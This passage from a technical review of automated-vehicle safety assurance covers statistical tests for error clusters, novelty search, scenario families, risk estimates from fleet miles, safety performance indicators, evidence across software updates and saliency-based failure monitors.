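Many of these patterns will be accidental. Suppose the detector misclassifies 2% of large vehicles and the program forms 200 groups of 50 cases. One group contains five errors, a rate of 10%. If errors occurred at random, a given group would have only a 0.32% chance of containing five or more. But with 200 groups, the chance that at least one contains five or more is about 47%.

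The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the accepted error probability by the number of groups. To keep the chance of any false discovery below 5%, each group must pass a threshold of 0.025%, which here means at least seven errors in 50. But this calculation assumes that the program formed the groups without using the errors. Slice discovery does use them, so a group may contain seven errors because the program gathered them there.

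Fresh data solves this problem. The engineers might choose the ten most suspicious groups, keep their names unchanged, and collect 50 new cases of each. The new errors can't have influenced the grouping. With only ten tests, the threshold also rises to 0.5%, and five errors in 50 are enough to meet it.

If the aim is only to decide what to investigate, engineers may accept a few false leads. The Benjamini-Hochberg method sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest and accepts the first k groups, where k is the largest number for which

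p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) · q

When the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false leads among the accepted groups at or below q. With ten groups and q = 10%, a group with a probability of 1% always passes. A claim in a safety case should meet the stricter Bonferroni threshold.

Both corrections fail if the cases aren't independent. Fifty images of one bus count as a single encounter, and the fresh cases should come from other days and places. Even when a slice passes the test, engineers need a separate analysis to find the cause of the errors. School buses, for example, drive mostly in the morning and afternoon, when the sun may be low, so the errors could come from the light, the buses or both.

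### Searching for scenarios without a category

Novelty search ranks recordings by how little they resemble earlier ones. Engineers turn each clip into an embedding z, based on the images, the paths of the road users or both, and compute the average distance to the k most similar clips in the archive:

N(x) = (1/k) · Σⱼ ‖z(x) − z(xⱼ)‖

A high score can come from a new scenario, a dirty lens or a tracking error. Grouping the high-scoring clips helps tell these apart. DBSCAN, a clustering method that Lamrani (2020) uses in *Operational Safety Verification of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, forms a group wherever enough points lie close together and treats isolated points as noise. Several similar clips from different cars are good candidates for a new scenario. An isolated clip is more likely to be a glitch, but engineers shouldn't delete it because it could be the first record of a new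 scenario.

Whether a clip is new depends on the archive it is compared with. Davidson and colleagues describe the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left quickly before the oncoming traffic sets off. This is illegal but common in Pittsburgh. If a developer has collected all its data elsewhere, the first Pittsburgh left will get a high score, but the hundredth will look ordinary.

The results of a novelty search also depend on what the embedding represents. A car that smoothly passes a stopped school bus follows the same path as a car passing a parked truck, so a search over paths would rank it as ordinary. A search over images might flag the clip because of the bus's flashing lights. But a clip can be novel without the car having done anything wrong. Someone who knows the traffic rules has to watch the clip and decide whether it shows a recording error, a variant of a known scenario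 or a new scenario, and whether the car behaved safely.

This review limits how much data a developer can search. Davidson and colleagues watched every video in their validation and test sets to find interactions that their functions couldn't express. That was feasible because the 300 recordings total about 75 minutes. The fleet of 3,000 cars in the earlier example, each uploading 60 ten-second clips a day, would produce 500 hours of video daily. A team could watch the 1,000 highest-ranked clips in under three hours. It should also watch a random sample of lower-ranked clips to learn what the ranking misses. Once the reviewers have described a new scenario, engineers can write a query for it and search the archive for more cases.

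Some companies publish collections of rare events. Waymo's 2025 data set for end-to-end driving, in which a single model goes from camera images to a planned path, contains 4,021 segments of situations that occur with a frequency of less than 0.03%, such as unusual roadworks or debris on the road. Human raters also scored several possible paths, since the one the car took is rarely the only acceptable one. NVIDIA's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* uses a test set selected from a large collection of driving data. Each scenario is labeled with a key moment and the chain of causes that should determine what the car does.

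Such collections are useful for testing whether a system can handle unusual situations, but less useful for testing whether a developer can discover those situations, because somebody has already found every event in the collections.

### From one recorded event to a family of tests

Engineers learn when the system would fail by turning a recorded event into a family of scenarios with adjustable parameters, because the recording shows only what happened once.

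Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s when a van cuts in 20 m ahead at 17 m/s. The closing speed is 8 m/s, so the time to collision (TTC) is 20 / 8 = 2.5 seconds. The car starts to brake after one second, slows at 6 m/s², and comes no closer than 6.7 m to the van. Nobody is hurt, and the recording goes to the developer.

Engineers first reconstruct the event in a simulator from the recorded positions and speeds. The positions need smoothing because a 1 m jump in the van's measured position between two frames a tenth of a second apart makes the van appear to gain 10 m/s. The engineers then run the same software version that was in the car. The simulated car should brake at about the same moment as the real one and come about as close to the van. If it doesn't, they have to correct the reconstruction before changing anything else.

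The next step is to choose what to vary. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) creates families of scenarios by combining the conditions in the operational design domain with the behaviours the car must master, such as responding to a cut-in. It uses an existing model to sort the conditions into six layers. For the van, an engineer working through these layers would consider a bend in the road, a different speed limit, a lane closed for roadworks, other vehicles nearby, rain or low sun, and missing map data.

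In the simplest version, only the gap g, the closing speed c and the car's reaction delay τ vary. If the van keeps its speed and the car brakes at b, the car avoids a collision when

g > c·τ + c² / (2b)

Dividing by c gives the same condition in terms of TTC:

TTC > τ + c / (2b)

The table shows the boundary of failure for b = 6 m/s².

| Closing speed | Gap needed, 1 s delay | TTC needed, 1 s delay | Gap needed, 2 s delay | TTC needed, 2 s delay |
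|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 7.1 m | 1.4 s | 12.1 m | 2.4 s |
| 8 m/s | 13.3 m | 1.7 s | 21.3 m | 2.7 s |
| 12 m/s | 24.0 m | 2.0 s | 36.0 m | 3.0 s |

In the recorded event, the 20 m gap was enough, but with one more second of delay the car would have hit the van. The table also shows that a fixed TTC threshold is only a rough guide, because with the same delay, a TTC of 1.8 seconds is enough at a closing speed of 8 m/s but not at 12 m/s.

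No formula gives the delay for real software, because it depends on when the perception network detects that the van is moving over. Engineers therefore have to find the boundary by running the software. With the gap fixed at 20 m, they might find that the car avoids the van at a closing speed of 8 m/s and hits it at 16 m/s. They then try 12 m/s, which causes a collision, and next 10 m/s, which the car avoids. Each run halves the remaining interval, so seven runs locate the boundary to within 0.1 m/s. If the delay stays at one second, the boundary is at about 10.6 m/s.

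This shortcut assumes there is only one boundary. A learned component may recognise the van at 8 and 10 m/s but miss it at 9, perhaps because at that speed the van is in front of a dark bridge at the critical moment. Engineers should therefore scatter some extra runs across the region that looks safe, although they still can't cover every combination.

Some combinations of parameter values in the family may never occur on the road. Op den Camp and de Gelder recommend using continuous driving data to estimate how often a scenario occurs and how its parameters vary. This keeps engineers from spending months on unrealistic scenarios, such as a van cutting in at an impossible speed.

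### Simulator errors and drivers who do not react

The simulator can put the boundary in the wrong place. If the real car brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 6, the critical closing speed for a 20 m gap falls from 10.6 to 10.0 m/s. If the braking is correct but the real delay is two seconds instead of one, the critical speed falls to 7.6 m/s. So an error in the delay matters much more here, and the delay is also harder to simulate. For example, artificial images may show the van with sharper edges than a real camera would, and the network may then recognise it sooner.

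Op den Camp and de Gelder say that validating simulation models is a challenge, and call for tests on a track or public road to validate and complement the virtual ones. Developers can't repeat every simulated run on a track, but they can repeat a few near the boundary with a soft dummy vehicle. If the real car consistently brakes half a second later than the simulated one, the boundary and any conclusion that depends on it are wrong.

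The easiest way to simulate other road users is to replay their recorded paths, but those paths were partly responses to what the automated car did. Suppose that in the recording, a driver behind came within 6 m of the automated car just after it had slowed to the van's speed. A new software version brakes just as hard but starts one second earlier, so at that same moment it is 8 m further back than the car in the recording. The replayed driver doesn't react, so the simulator reports a crash, although a real driver would probably have seen the brake lights and slowed down earlier too.

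Replay can also hide a danger. The van driver may have noticed the automated car approaching and sped up to make room. In the simulation, the van speeds up at the same moment in every variant, even if the automated car is now where the driver wouldn't have seen it.

Engineers can replace the recorded paths with simulated drivers who respond to the car, but these drivers behave only as their programmer expects people to. A model driver who always brakes within a second will make the car's sudden braking look safe. It is better to run the same family of scenarios with several driver models, including an attentive driver, a slow one and one who doesn't react. A crash that occurs with all of them is a stronger finding than one that occurs only when the driver behind doesn't react. If a crash depends on the choice of model, engineers need data on how people actually behave in that situation.

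### Learning a model of the deployed machine

The methods described so far look for unsafe situations one at a time. Lamrani instead uses field data to learn a model of how a deployed machine behaves, and checks whether that model can reach an unsafe state. This can reveal that the deployed machine differs from the design a regulator approved.

The model is a hybrid automaton, which combines separate modes of operation with equations for what happens in each. A thermostat, for example, has one mode in which the heater is off and the temperature falls, and another in which the heater is on and the temperature rises. It turns the heater on when the temperature drops to 70 degrees and off when it rises to 80.

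Lamrani's program, N-HyMn, builds such a model from the recorded inputs and outputs. It compares neighbouring stretches of data to find moments when the behaviour changes, and uses DBSCAN to group similar changes. It then fits equations for the conditions that trigger each change, the machine's output just after it, and the behaviour within each mode. Another program calculates every state that the learned model can reach. Lamrani compares these states with the unsafe ones and with the states that the approved design can reach:

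| States that the learned model can reach | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All those of the approved design, and none that are unsafe | Safe |
| Only some of those of the approved design, and none that are unsafe | Uncertain, more data needed |
| Some unsafe states, but within the error of the learned model | Uncertain |
| Unsafe states beyond that error | Unsafe |

Lamrani applied the method to the Medtronic MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump that adjusts its dose automatically, using data collected over three months from 60 people with type 1 diabetes. In one experiment, N-HyMn learned six candidate models, with two to seven modes each, without a description of the pump's design. The most accurate model had two modes, one of which added a dose for meals.

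In another experiment, Lamrani compared the pump's behaviour with its approved design. The model matched the early data but not the later data, as if the pump had changed its own settings. The certification documents at the US Food and Drug Administration didn't mention such a mechanism, but Lamrani found one in a patent application by the manufacturer. It describes a controller that periodically adjusts how strongly it responds to glucose readings. When Lamrani let N-HyMn try different values for this adjustment, the model matched one user's data over 200 minutes.

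The abstract of *Operational Data-Driven Feedback for Safety Evaluation of Agent-Based Cyber–Physical Systems* (2020), a journal article on the method, presents the detection of this undeclared mechanism as a result, but Lamrani writes in the thesis that the findings need further investigation. The caution is justified because a model with an extra value that can change over time will usually fit the data better, whether or not the pump contains the mechanism. A patent application doesn't prove that a product uses the invention either. The mismatch with the approved design would still give a regulator good reason to question the manufacturer.

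The method suits an insulin pump, whose main inputs and outputs are a few numbers. A car's cameras produce millions of values per second, and nobody could write a similarly small set of equations for how the car responds to them. Engineers could try the method on a simpler part of the car, such as the system that controls its distance from the vehicle ahead.

Even for the pump, a verdict of "safe" covers only behaviour that appears in the data. In Lamrani's experiment, N-HyMn needed at least ten examples of a change between modes to recognise it. If the pump had entered a dangerous mode nine times in three months, N-HyMn would have treated all nine as noise.

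## Estimating the risk that remains undiscovered

Engineers can't find every unsafe scenario by searching their recordings, because some won't be in them. The developer still has to decide whether the fleet is safe enough to keep running, so it needs to estimate the risk from scenarios that nobody has found.

### What miles without an event show

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death, and every mile carries the same small probability p of one. The chance of such a clean record is

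(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Engineers usually rule out any p that would have given the record less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

p ≤ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, if cars pass 3,000 stopped school buses without a violation, the bound is one violation per 1,000 encounters. The true rate could be anywhere below that, including zero.

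Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to road deaths. American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a developer would need

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles. But 275 million is a minimum. After one death, the bound rises to 4.74/n, and the fleet needs 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles.

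*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies in the car industry used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the estimate of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial formula above. It hardly affects the estimate of 8.8 billion miles, because the normal distribution works well for 96 deaths.

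Kalra and Paddock argued that developers can't prove safety by test driving before release. A commercial fleet accumulates miles much faster than a test fleet. If the 3,000 cars in the earlier example average 25 mph for ten hours a day, they cover 275 million miles in about a year. But the public is exposed to the risk during that year, before there are enough miles to measure it.

### What fleet crash comparisons establish

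Few companies have driven far enough to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that only their employer, Waymo, had published enough data for a rigorous comparison. The US regulator requires developers to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

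Scanlon and colleagues cite an analysis of about 57 million automated miles. The table shows how many crashes, injuries and deaths average American traffic would produce over that distance. The crash and injury estimates use the 2013 rates from Kalra and Paddock, and the death estimate uses the 2024 rate from Scanlon and colleagues.

| Outcome | US rate per 100 million miles | Expected in 57 million miles |
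|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 190 | 108 |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 44 |
| Deaths | 1.20 | 0.7 |

A fleet with only 22 injuries would almost certainly be safer than this average, since a fleet of average safety would have 22 or fewer less than once in 1,000 times if injuries were independent. The same mileage shows very little about deaths, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as average traffic would have a 50% chance of causing none. Even with no deaths, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate.

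The human crash rate used for comparison must also reflect where the robotaxis drive. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of San Francisco robotaxis that began operating in areas where human drivers crash less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, the fleet moved into denser areas, and the expected human crash rate rose to more than 30% above the county average. Using the county average would therefore make the early fleet look safer than it was and the later fleet look less safe. Peer reviewers can check how researchers adjusted for location, but not whether the company's data is complete. Scanlon and colleagues call for independent researchers to have access to that data.

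A crash rate includes harm from unidentified scenarios if they have already occurred, but it omits harm that happens without a crash. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that the San Francisco fire department recorded 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents had hurt anyone, but they could delay an ambulance. Eleven of them occurred in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district, so risk can be concentrated in one area even when the citywide average is good.

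### The chance that the next event is new

The rule of three treats all events alike. To find out how much remains undiscovered, engineers can sort their recorded events into types and look at how many types have appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event belongs to an unseen type is

P(new) ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of events and N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If 10,000 recorded events include 40 such singletons, the estimate is 0.4%.

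This works because engineers can remove any one of the 10,000 events and treat it as the next to arrive. Its type is new to the remaining 9,999 only if it was a singleton. This is true of 40 of the 10,000 events, so the chance of a new type is 40 in 10,000. The calculation doesn't require a list of the missing types or even their number.

The result depends heavily on what engineers count as a type. These invented figures show the same 10,000 events sorted in four ways:

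| How engineers sort the events | Types seen once | Chance that the next event is new |
|---|---|---|
| By manoeuvre, such as a cut-in | 2 | 0.02% |
| By manoeuvre, road type and weather | 40 | 0.4% |
| Also by speed, light and nearby vehicles | 900 | 9% |
| Each event is its own type | 10,000 | 100% |

A developer could make the undiscovered share look small by choosing broad scenario types. Engineers should define the types before counting and report the definition with the estimate. One sensible definition is that two events belong to the same type if the same correction would deal with both.

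Dependent events can also make the estimate too low. Suppose five cars pass the same badly marked roadworks and each records an event. That type of event then has five records, so it isn't a singleton, although the fleet has encountered only one such place. If all 10,000 records came in groups of five, there would be no singletons and the estimate would be zero. Counting each group once might give 40 singletons among 2,000 encounters, or 2%.

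The formula also assumes that the next event comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, so data from a summer in Phoenix can't provide an estimate for a winter in Chicago. The estimate excludes events that the recording rules never save, such as smooth violations.

Even a correct estimate gives only the frequency of new types, not their severity. The missing 0.4% could be plastic bags that make the car brake gently or children whom the car fails to detect. Many of the new types will be scenarios the car handles safely. Engineers can use the number to decide whether to keep searching, but they can't convert it into expected injuries without making assumptions about harm that go beyond the data.

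### Many rare scenarios

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that finding and fixing failures one at a time may barely reduce the total risk. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. After both have driven a billion miles, engineers fix every type of surprise they have seen. The last row of the table shows the result of applying the Good–Turing formula to the singleton counts implied by his assumptions.

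| | Few types | Many types |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Types seen | Practically all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the corrections | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |
| Good–Turing chance that the next surprise is new | 0.005% | 99% |

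If there are 100,000 types of surprise, driving a billion miles and making about 1,000 corrections reduces the rate of surprises by only 1%. To halve the rate, the fleet of 3,000 cars would have to drive about 69 billion miles, which would take about 250 years. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because the many rare types together account for much of the total.

Heavy tails also cause trouble for engineers who assess hazards individually. A surprise that happens once in 100 billion miles looks acceptable by itself, but 100,000 different surprises that rare would together happen about once in a million miles, which is too often. Koopman and Widen point out that carmakers tend to call a system safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, instead bases acceptability on the overall risk and strongly recommends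 adding up the individual risks.

Koopman invented these figures to illustrate the argument, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) gives a reason to take the possibility of a heavy tail seriously. Dangerous events are rare, and they can occur under a vast number of combinations of driving variables.

The argument depends on how far each correction generalises. Koopman's example assumes that a correction removes only the type of surprise that engineers saw. If retraining on one surprise also removed 99 other types chosen at random, the same 1,000 or so corrections would remove about 63% of the types, and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles. Learned components may generalise in this way, since they are trained to generalise. But in the essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*,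 Koopman warns that retraining may not fix even the case it was meant to fix, and cites Waymo's trouble with school buses.

School buses are an awkward example for the heavy-tail argument, though. Tech Brew (2026) reports that many publicised robotaxi failures, including those around school buses, aren't classified as edge cases because the situations are relatively common. Koopman answers that an edge case is anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. By this definition, any mistake without an equipment defect is an edge case. The definition may help engineers look for missing data, but it means a mistake alone isn't evidence for a heavy tail. The evidence has to come from how often different types of mistake occur.

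A developer could test Koopman's argument by plotting the number of new types of surprise per million miles while keeping the definition of a type, the roads and the recording rules constant. The results would support the argument if, after hundreds of corrections, the rate of new types stayed almost flat, most surprises were still new, and the total rate of surprises had hardly fallen. They would count against it if new types became scarce, repeated types made up most events, or one correction prevented many failures that nobody had recorded. Falling crash numbers alone wouldn't settle the question, because the fleet might have moved to easier roads.

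Even with a heavy tail, the developer may be able to learn from harmless activations before anyone gets hurt. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, suggest a safety argument based on aggressively reporting unusual situations and near misses, and responding before a similar case causes a loss. They add that the argument must cover edge cases that affect many vehicles at once. In a city-wide power cut, for example, the developer has no time to learn from the first car.

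### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to check the safety case against field data. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, and a breach means that a claim in the safety case may be false. Suppose one claim is that the car illegally passes a stopped school bus in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. The indicator is the share of violations in a random sample of encounters, and its threshold is one in 10,000. A breach contradicts the claim even if no child was nearby.

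Indicators can track the assumptions in a safety case as well as accidents. An assumption that has no indicator can become false without anyone noticing. If the safety case assumes that remote staff answer within ten seconds, the developer can measure their response times. If it assumes that engineers have found nearly all the relevant scenarios, the developer can track how often new types of scenario appear.

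Rare events occur irregularly. If the true rate is one violation in 10,000 encounters, a sample of 10,000 encounters will contain three or more violations about 8% of the time. A developer that investigates every such sample will waste effort, but one that waits for many more violations may miss a slow deterioration.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart solves part of this problem by adding up small excesses over time. For a weekly count xₜ, engineers compute

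Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

and raise an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. They choose k between the acceptable rate λ₀ and a rate λ₁ that they want to detect quickly. For random, independent events, the best value is

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀)

If two unexplained hard-braking events a week are acceptable and four are not, k is 2.9, which we can round to 3. With h = 5, the chart might develop like this:

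| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The alarm comes in week 8, when S rises above 5. At the acceptable rate, this chart would raise a false alarm about once every eight years on average. If the rate doubled, the chart would take about six weeks to signal the change. A simpler rule that raises an alarm in any week with seven or more events would give a false alarm about every four years and take an average of nine weeks to signal a doubled rate.

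The weekly count also depends on how much the fleet drives. When mileage doubles, engineers must double k, or the chart will raise an alarm just because the fleet drove more. They should also adjust k for the seasons. Borth and colleagues account for seasons by comparing each indicator with the value they expect under the current conditions. They also suggest comparing vehicles. If every car in a city detects fewer pedestrians, the streets may be emptier, but if only one car does, its camera is a more likely cause.

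### Estimating performance by situation

Because errors can cluster in particular conditions, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate estimate for each situation, such as fog at dawn, and combining the estimates according to how often each situation occurs. For a situation with r successes and s failures, they calculate

Expected success rate = (r + aW) / (r + s + W)

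Uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

Here a is the success rate assumed before seeing any data, and W is the weight of that assumption. With a = 0.5 and W = 2, five successes and 17 failures give an expected success rate of 6/24, or 25%, and an uncertainty of 2/24, or 0.083. If a car can't identify its situation with certainty, it can divide the evidence, for instance by counting 0.8 of a failure towards rain and 0.2 towards dry weather.

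Herd and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation with eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates were close to the true success rates, though less certain for rare situations. They then trained an object detector, YOLOv12, on the public driving dataset BDD100K and counted how many of the people in the dataset's validation images it found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
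|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure of 65.3% does not show the poor result in fog. Combining the separate estimates gives the same figure but with about 21 times the uncertainty, because this method accounts for how little is known about some situations.

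A sample of 22 people is enough to suggest a serious weakness in fog but too small to measure it. If the detections were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 45%. But several of the people may have been in the same image, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. A missed pedestrian directly in front of the car also counts the same as one far away behind a parked van.

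A realistic operational design domain has dozens of features, so dividing the data by combinations of features would leave most combinations with few cases or none. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that their overall estimate excludes situations that nobody has met or thought of, so it can't replace a search for unknown scenarios. The method also gives old evidence as much weight as new, which can make the estimate overconfident if performance changes.

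### Incomplete failure records

The records used to estimate risk often lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, and examine what happens if the log includes the number of failures but not their type.

Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a few beliefs that an assessor can justify, such as 90% confidence that the monitor meets its design target. Many probability distributions fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the monitor after accounting for the observed successes and failures. It therefore seems safe to apply to an incomplete log.

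Omitting the type of failure from the log makes no difference if there have been no failures. In an example with one failure after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor would need about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence if the log gave the type, but about a thousandth of that number would appear to be enough if it didn't. Under a weaker starting belief, which allows that a good monitor might almost never make one type of error, no number of correct decisions would restore confidence once the assessor knew the type.

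Less information about failures can make the assessor more confident in a monitor. Suppose a good monitor might sometimes intervene unnecessarily but would almost never miss a danger. A recorded miss is then strong evidence that the monitor isn't a good one. If the log says only "failure", the monitor could have intervened unnecessarily, so the assessor has less reason to worry. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest result. For two failures, the possible combinations are two misses, two unnecessary interventions, or one of each.

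These results come from theorems and invented scenarios with extremely strict targets, so the factor of 1,000 doesn't apply to any particular fleet. But the cause is general, which gives developers a reason to record the type of every failure. This takes some work, because when a monitor makes a car brake, engineers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise to determine whether braking was necessary.

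Salako and Muhammad also considered the case where decisions aren't independent. As correct decisions accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run of successes may only show that the car has been driving in persistently easy conditions.

### Whether evidence survives a software update

Each of these estimates applies to one version of the software. Koopman's mailing-list message *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) lists software updates, perhaps weekly, among the limits of the RAND calculation, because each update may invalidate previous experience. A retrained network can behave differently in any scenario, including ones it used to handle well, so the cautious response is to restart the count after every update.

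But restarting the count with each update would leave too few miles per version to show anything useful about deaths. The fleet of 3,000 cars drives about 5.25 million miles a week. If the software were updated weekly and no deaths occurred, the upper bound for each version would be 57 deaths per 100 million miles, about 50 times the human rate. Ten years without a death would not lower that bound, because each version would still have only one week of driving.

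The Bayesian reply is that the old miles still provide some information, because most of the system usually stays the same. Engineers can give them a weight w between 0 and 1:

Effective miles = w · (old miles) + new miles

Suppose the old version drove 275 million miles without a death and the new one has driven 5.25 million. If engineers start by treating all death rates as equally likely, the 95% upper bound on the rate is again 3 divided by the effective miles.

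| Weight of the old miles | Upper bound, deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 (restart the count) | 57 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 (ignore the update) | 1.1 |

The answer depends almost entirely on w, which engineers can't determine from the new miles. They can support a high w by showing that the update changed little and by running the new version on old recordings. But Koopman and colleagues caution that software which passes a set of tests after debugging is free only of the faults those tests can find.

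A single weight also describes the danger poorly, because an update may leave nearly everything unchanged and make one scenario much worse. Engineers can instead estimate the probability of such a change. If they think there is a 1% chance that the update introduced a fault that kills someone every ten million miles, a week without a death lowers that chance only to about 0.6%. Most of their confidence in the update still comes from what they believed before the release.

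Salako and Muhammad describe earlier research that carries evidence over more carefully. Some of it assumes that the new version is an improvement, and some uses the assessor's prior confidence that the software has no faults. Another approach is to release the system in stages, so that only a few cars are exposed to the early risk until safe operation justifies a larger release. This limits the harm from a bad update even if the assumption of improvement is wrong. The same reasoning applies when a fleet enters a new city, because the miles already driven can become less relevant there even if the software has not changed.

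## Explaining failures and alarms

Fleet statistics can show that a car passes stopped school buses too often, but not why. The people who need to know why have different decisions to make and different amounts of time to make them.

| Who | Decision | Time available | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | What to change in the software | Days to months | The faulty component and the conditions that make it fail |
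| Remote assistant | Whether the car may continue | Seconds | What the car has detected and why it stopped |
| Investigator | What led to a crash and who was responsible | Months | A sequence of events that others can check against the recording |
| User | When to watch the road or take over | Before and during a journey | The situations in which the system is unreliable |

A remote assistant can act on a message that the car has stopped for an unidentified vehicle with flashing lights. An engineer also needs to know why the perception software couldn't identify the vehicle.

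An explanation is faithful if it states what produced the software's output. A faithful explanation can still describe what was on the road incorrectly. If the software classified a school bus as a truck, "the car kept going because the vehicle was a truck" is faithful even though the classification was wrong. A plausible explanation unrelated to how the software reached its output is worse, because it leads engineers to examine the wrong component.

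### Attention maps as a warning of failure

An attention map, or saliency map, highlights the pixels that most affect a network's output. One common method, SmoothGrad, computes

h(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∂f(x + εᵢ)/∂x

Here f(x) is the output for image x, such as a steering angle, and each εᵢ is random noise. The derivative at a pixel shows how much the angle would change if that pixel changed slightly. Because this derivative can differ sharply between nearly identical images, the method averages it over n noisy copies of x.

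Engineers mostly use these maps for debugging, but *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) used them to predict errors. A second network learned to predict a driving network's steering error, and its predictions were better from saliency maps than from camera images. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) removed the need for examples of errors with *ThirdEye*. They observed that a driving network's attention normally falls on the edges of the lane, and that much of it can shift to the background shortly before the car leaves the road. ThirdEye reduces each map to a single score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set on normal driving, as SelfOracle does with reconstruction errors.

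One of the two best scores measures how much the attention map changes between frames. As printed, its formula averages signed changes over all pixels, so if attention moved from the road to the trees but its total stayed the same, the changes would cancel out.

With the frame-to-frame score, ThirdEye predicted 98% of 349 failures in the Udacity simulator three seconds ahead, compared with 75% for SelfOracle. Bad weather and darkness caused about a third of the failures, and the rest came from driving networks with deliberate training faults.

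In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) repeated the comparison on 265 failures from the same collection of simulations and added ensembles to the methods compared. Two of the three researchers had worked on ThirdEye. The table gives averages over warning times of one to three seconds. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of failures that the monitor predicted.

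| Monitor | Precision, 2022 | Recall, 2022 | Precision, 2024 | Recall, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 44% | 99% | 24% | 88% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 86% | 60% | 79% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | Not tested | Not tested | 79% | 96% |

On a combined score that gives recall more weight, ThirdEye scored 85 and SelfOracle 57 in the first study, but ThirdEye scored 66 and SelfOracle 75 in the second. The second study measured the warning windows with each simulation's real frame rate instead of a fixed 15 frames, and used each monitor's best-performing threshold. The ranking therefore seems to depend on details of the measurement. ThirdEye was also 105 times slower than the ensembles because it has to compute a map for every image.

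Attention maps still had an advantage over SelfOracle when the fault was in the network and the weather was sunny. ThirdEye, which uses attention maps, predicted 95% of those failures. SelfOracle predicted 57%, because the images looked normal. But the ensemble of ten also predicted 95%, with no false alarms.

A monitor can also score well for an uninteresting reason. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined monitors that use a driving network's internal values. When failure was defined as a wrong heading, failures were rare on straight roads and common in turns. Predicting failures from the driving command alone, such as "turn left", scored 0.795 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A monitor could therefore score well by detecting turns, even if it couldn't tell good turns from bad ones.

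### What a faithfulness test can prove

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and other researchers published a simple check for saliency maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so its saliency maps should change. For some methods, such as guided backpropagation, the maps hardly changed and mostly traced edges in the image. Such maps can look convincing because an object's outline seems like a sensible thing to attend to. As another check, the researchers retrained networks on shuffled labels. Plain gradients, which SmoothGrad averages, passed the checks.

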